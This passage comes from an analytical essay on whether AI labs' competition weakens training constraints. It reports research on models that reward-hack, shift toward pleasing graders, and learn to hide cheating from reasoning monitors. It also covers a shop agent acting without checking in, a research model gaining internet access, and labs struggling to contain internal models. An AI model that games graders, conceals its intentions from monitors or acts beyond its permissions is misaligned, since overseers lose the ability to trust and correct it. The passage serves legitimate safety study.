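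They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Reward hacking in training could thus produce a more general loss of deference, although this model was deliberately trained to cheat, whereas a developer would normally try to prevent cheating.

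A summary of Anthropic's documents supports the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5's internal activity differs between environments that are easy to cheat and those that are hard to cheat, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the training reward fell, so attention to the grader seems to earn reward. This gives a developer some reason to leave that attention in place. But interfering with a model's internal activity can also damage useful skills, and a lower training reward need not mean a lower benchmark score.

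This evidence supports one part of the concern, that training for outcomes can weaken deference, but it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped any training constraints. All the o3 checkpoints come from one run, so the experiment can't show whether a KL penalty or a horizon limit would have changed the trend. The run also didn't include the safety training that a developer can add before release.

The effect may also be specific to some kinds of training. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 may have had too little reinforcement learning for the effect to appear, or o3's training may have had some feature that Olmo 3's lacked, which only OpenAI can check.

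### Why reward-seeking might spread

Some recent theory treats training as a form of natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training multiplies the probability of each attempt by its reward, the equation takes a simple form:

change in a trait's share = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

In the earlier example, the shop agent continues without checking in on 10% of its attempts. It passes 70% of the time when it continues and 50% when it asks first, for an average reward of 0.52. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.7 − 0.1 × 0.52, or 0.018. Dividing by 0.52 gives an increase of 0.035, so after one round the agent continues without checking in on 13.5% of its attempts.

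According to the equation, a trait only has to correlate with reward to spread. For example, pushing on would spread if it happened to be common in attempts that used a better debugging method, even if it contributed nothing to their success. In the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, traits that correlated with reward became more common, traits that correlated with failure became rarer, and a trait that appeared in no attempt could not change.

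Teun van der Weij and colleagues develop a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The framework separates the pressures in training that make a trait more common, so that researchers can measure each one. They also predict that, with computing power fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

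Suppose a developer trains for 1,000 updates, split evenly across environments. With 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them is practiced for 100 updates. With 1,000 environments, it is practiced for one. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can help in every environment, so it is practiced for up to 1,000 updates in both cases. In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL* similarly found that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking prevail even if it starts out very rare, and that the variety required grows steadily as the starting probability shrinks.

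If that is right, competition could make agents less deferential even if developers keep all their training constraints. A developer that wants to do well on many benchmarks has good reason to train on as many kinds of task as it can. Zhipu, for example, used more than 10,000 software environments for GLM-5. Such training might turn an agent into a reward-seeker, but it also teaches general skills, which customers want too. The prediction has some support from the experiment on o3 and none from the one on Olmo 3. Neither experiment varied the number of environments, so the prediction remains mostly theoretical.

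### Costs that OpenAI accepted

OpenAI has given up some benchmark points and some time for safety in 2026, which a company that cared only about rank would not do. These choices have rarely involved a training constraint.

OpenAI lost little more than a row in its launch tables when it withdrew from SWE-bench Verified, since it had little to gain from a benchmark with so many faulty tasks. The decision changed how OpenAI measured its models but did not affect how it trained them.

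Axios reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. A broader pause followed from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. About 75 days separate the GPT-6 Astra system card from the date Gray Swan gives for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an eleven-day pause equals roughly a seventh of the interval between two such models. That delay matters for a company whose rivals also release several models a year, but OpenAI resumed training afterwards.

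The rules that came with the restart are more relevant. Frontier training at OpenAI now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The internet rule is a constraint on training in the ordinary sense, because it restricts what an agent can practise. It might lower scores on Terminal-Bench, where agents may use the internet, or it might prevent a later loss of points by keeping agents from learning to look up answers that a regrade would disallow. It isn't a KL penalty or a horizon limit, so an agent in a sealed sandbox can still move far from its original policy and learn a 30-step scheme.

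OpenAI has also argued for limiting what its rewards cover. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained coding agents with a penalty for visible reasoning about cheating. A light penalty made the agents more capable and better behaved. Under heavier training, they learned to hide their intentions and kept cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against strong pressure on visible reasoning, and accepted that developers might have to give up some performance to keep it readable.

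Of these examples, this one comes closest to a safety constraint on training that a closed developer has defended despite a possible loss of points. It also complicates the claim about the KL penalty. In experiments by Golechha and colleagues, a KL penalty on reasoning was itself a form of pressure that made models hide their cheating. A developer that wants to avoid putting pressure on reasoning therefore has a safety reason to remove the penalty from it. If OpenAI did train a model without the penalty, an outsider could not tell whether it had done so for speed, for scores or to keep the model's reasoning honest.

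### Employees' accounts and company replies

Several people left OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and criticised them publicly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither company was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

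OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers in October, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the three reject this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. OpenAI says the dismissals were unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. The accusation is the part of the dispute most relevant to competition, since a company's interests include winning customers from rivals. But the dispute was about how the researchers had communicated with METR, not how OpenAI trains its agents.

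In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had struggled to contain or control models far more powerful than their public ones. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

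An unreleased model has no launch score, so a company would lose much more rank by holding back its strongest models than by keeping a KL penalty that lowers its score by a point or two. Both replies are conditional, though, and a company can still benefit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research. If the employees are right that the models are hard to control, training has failed to make them deferential, but that can happen without anyone dropping a constraint.

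None of these accounts, as reported, mentions benchmark scores, regularization or planning horizons, and none attributes a change in training to a rival's launch. This is weak evidence against the claim. People who resign over safety have good reason to name a safeguard that their employer gave up for a better score, but confidentiality agreements may keep them from discussing training settings, and someone who writes safety reports may never see those settings. An employee who regarded the KL penalty as a setting for speed and stability, as the developers of open-weight models did, would also have no reason to mention it when resigning over safety.
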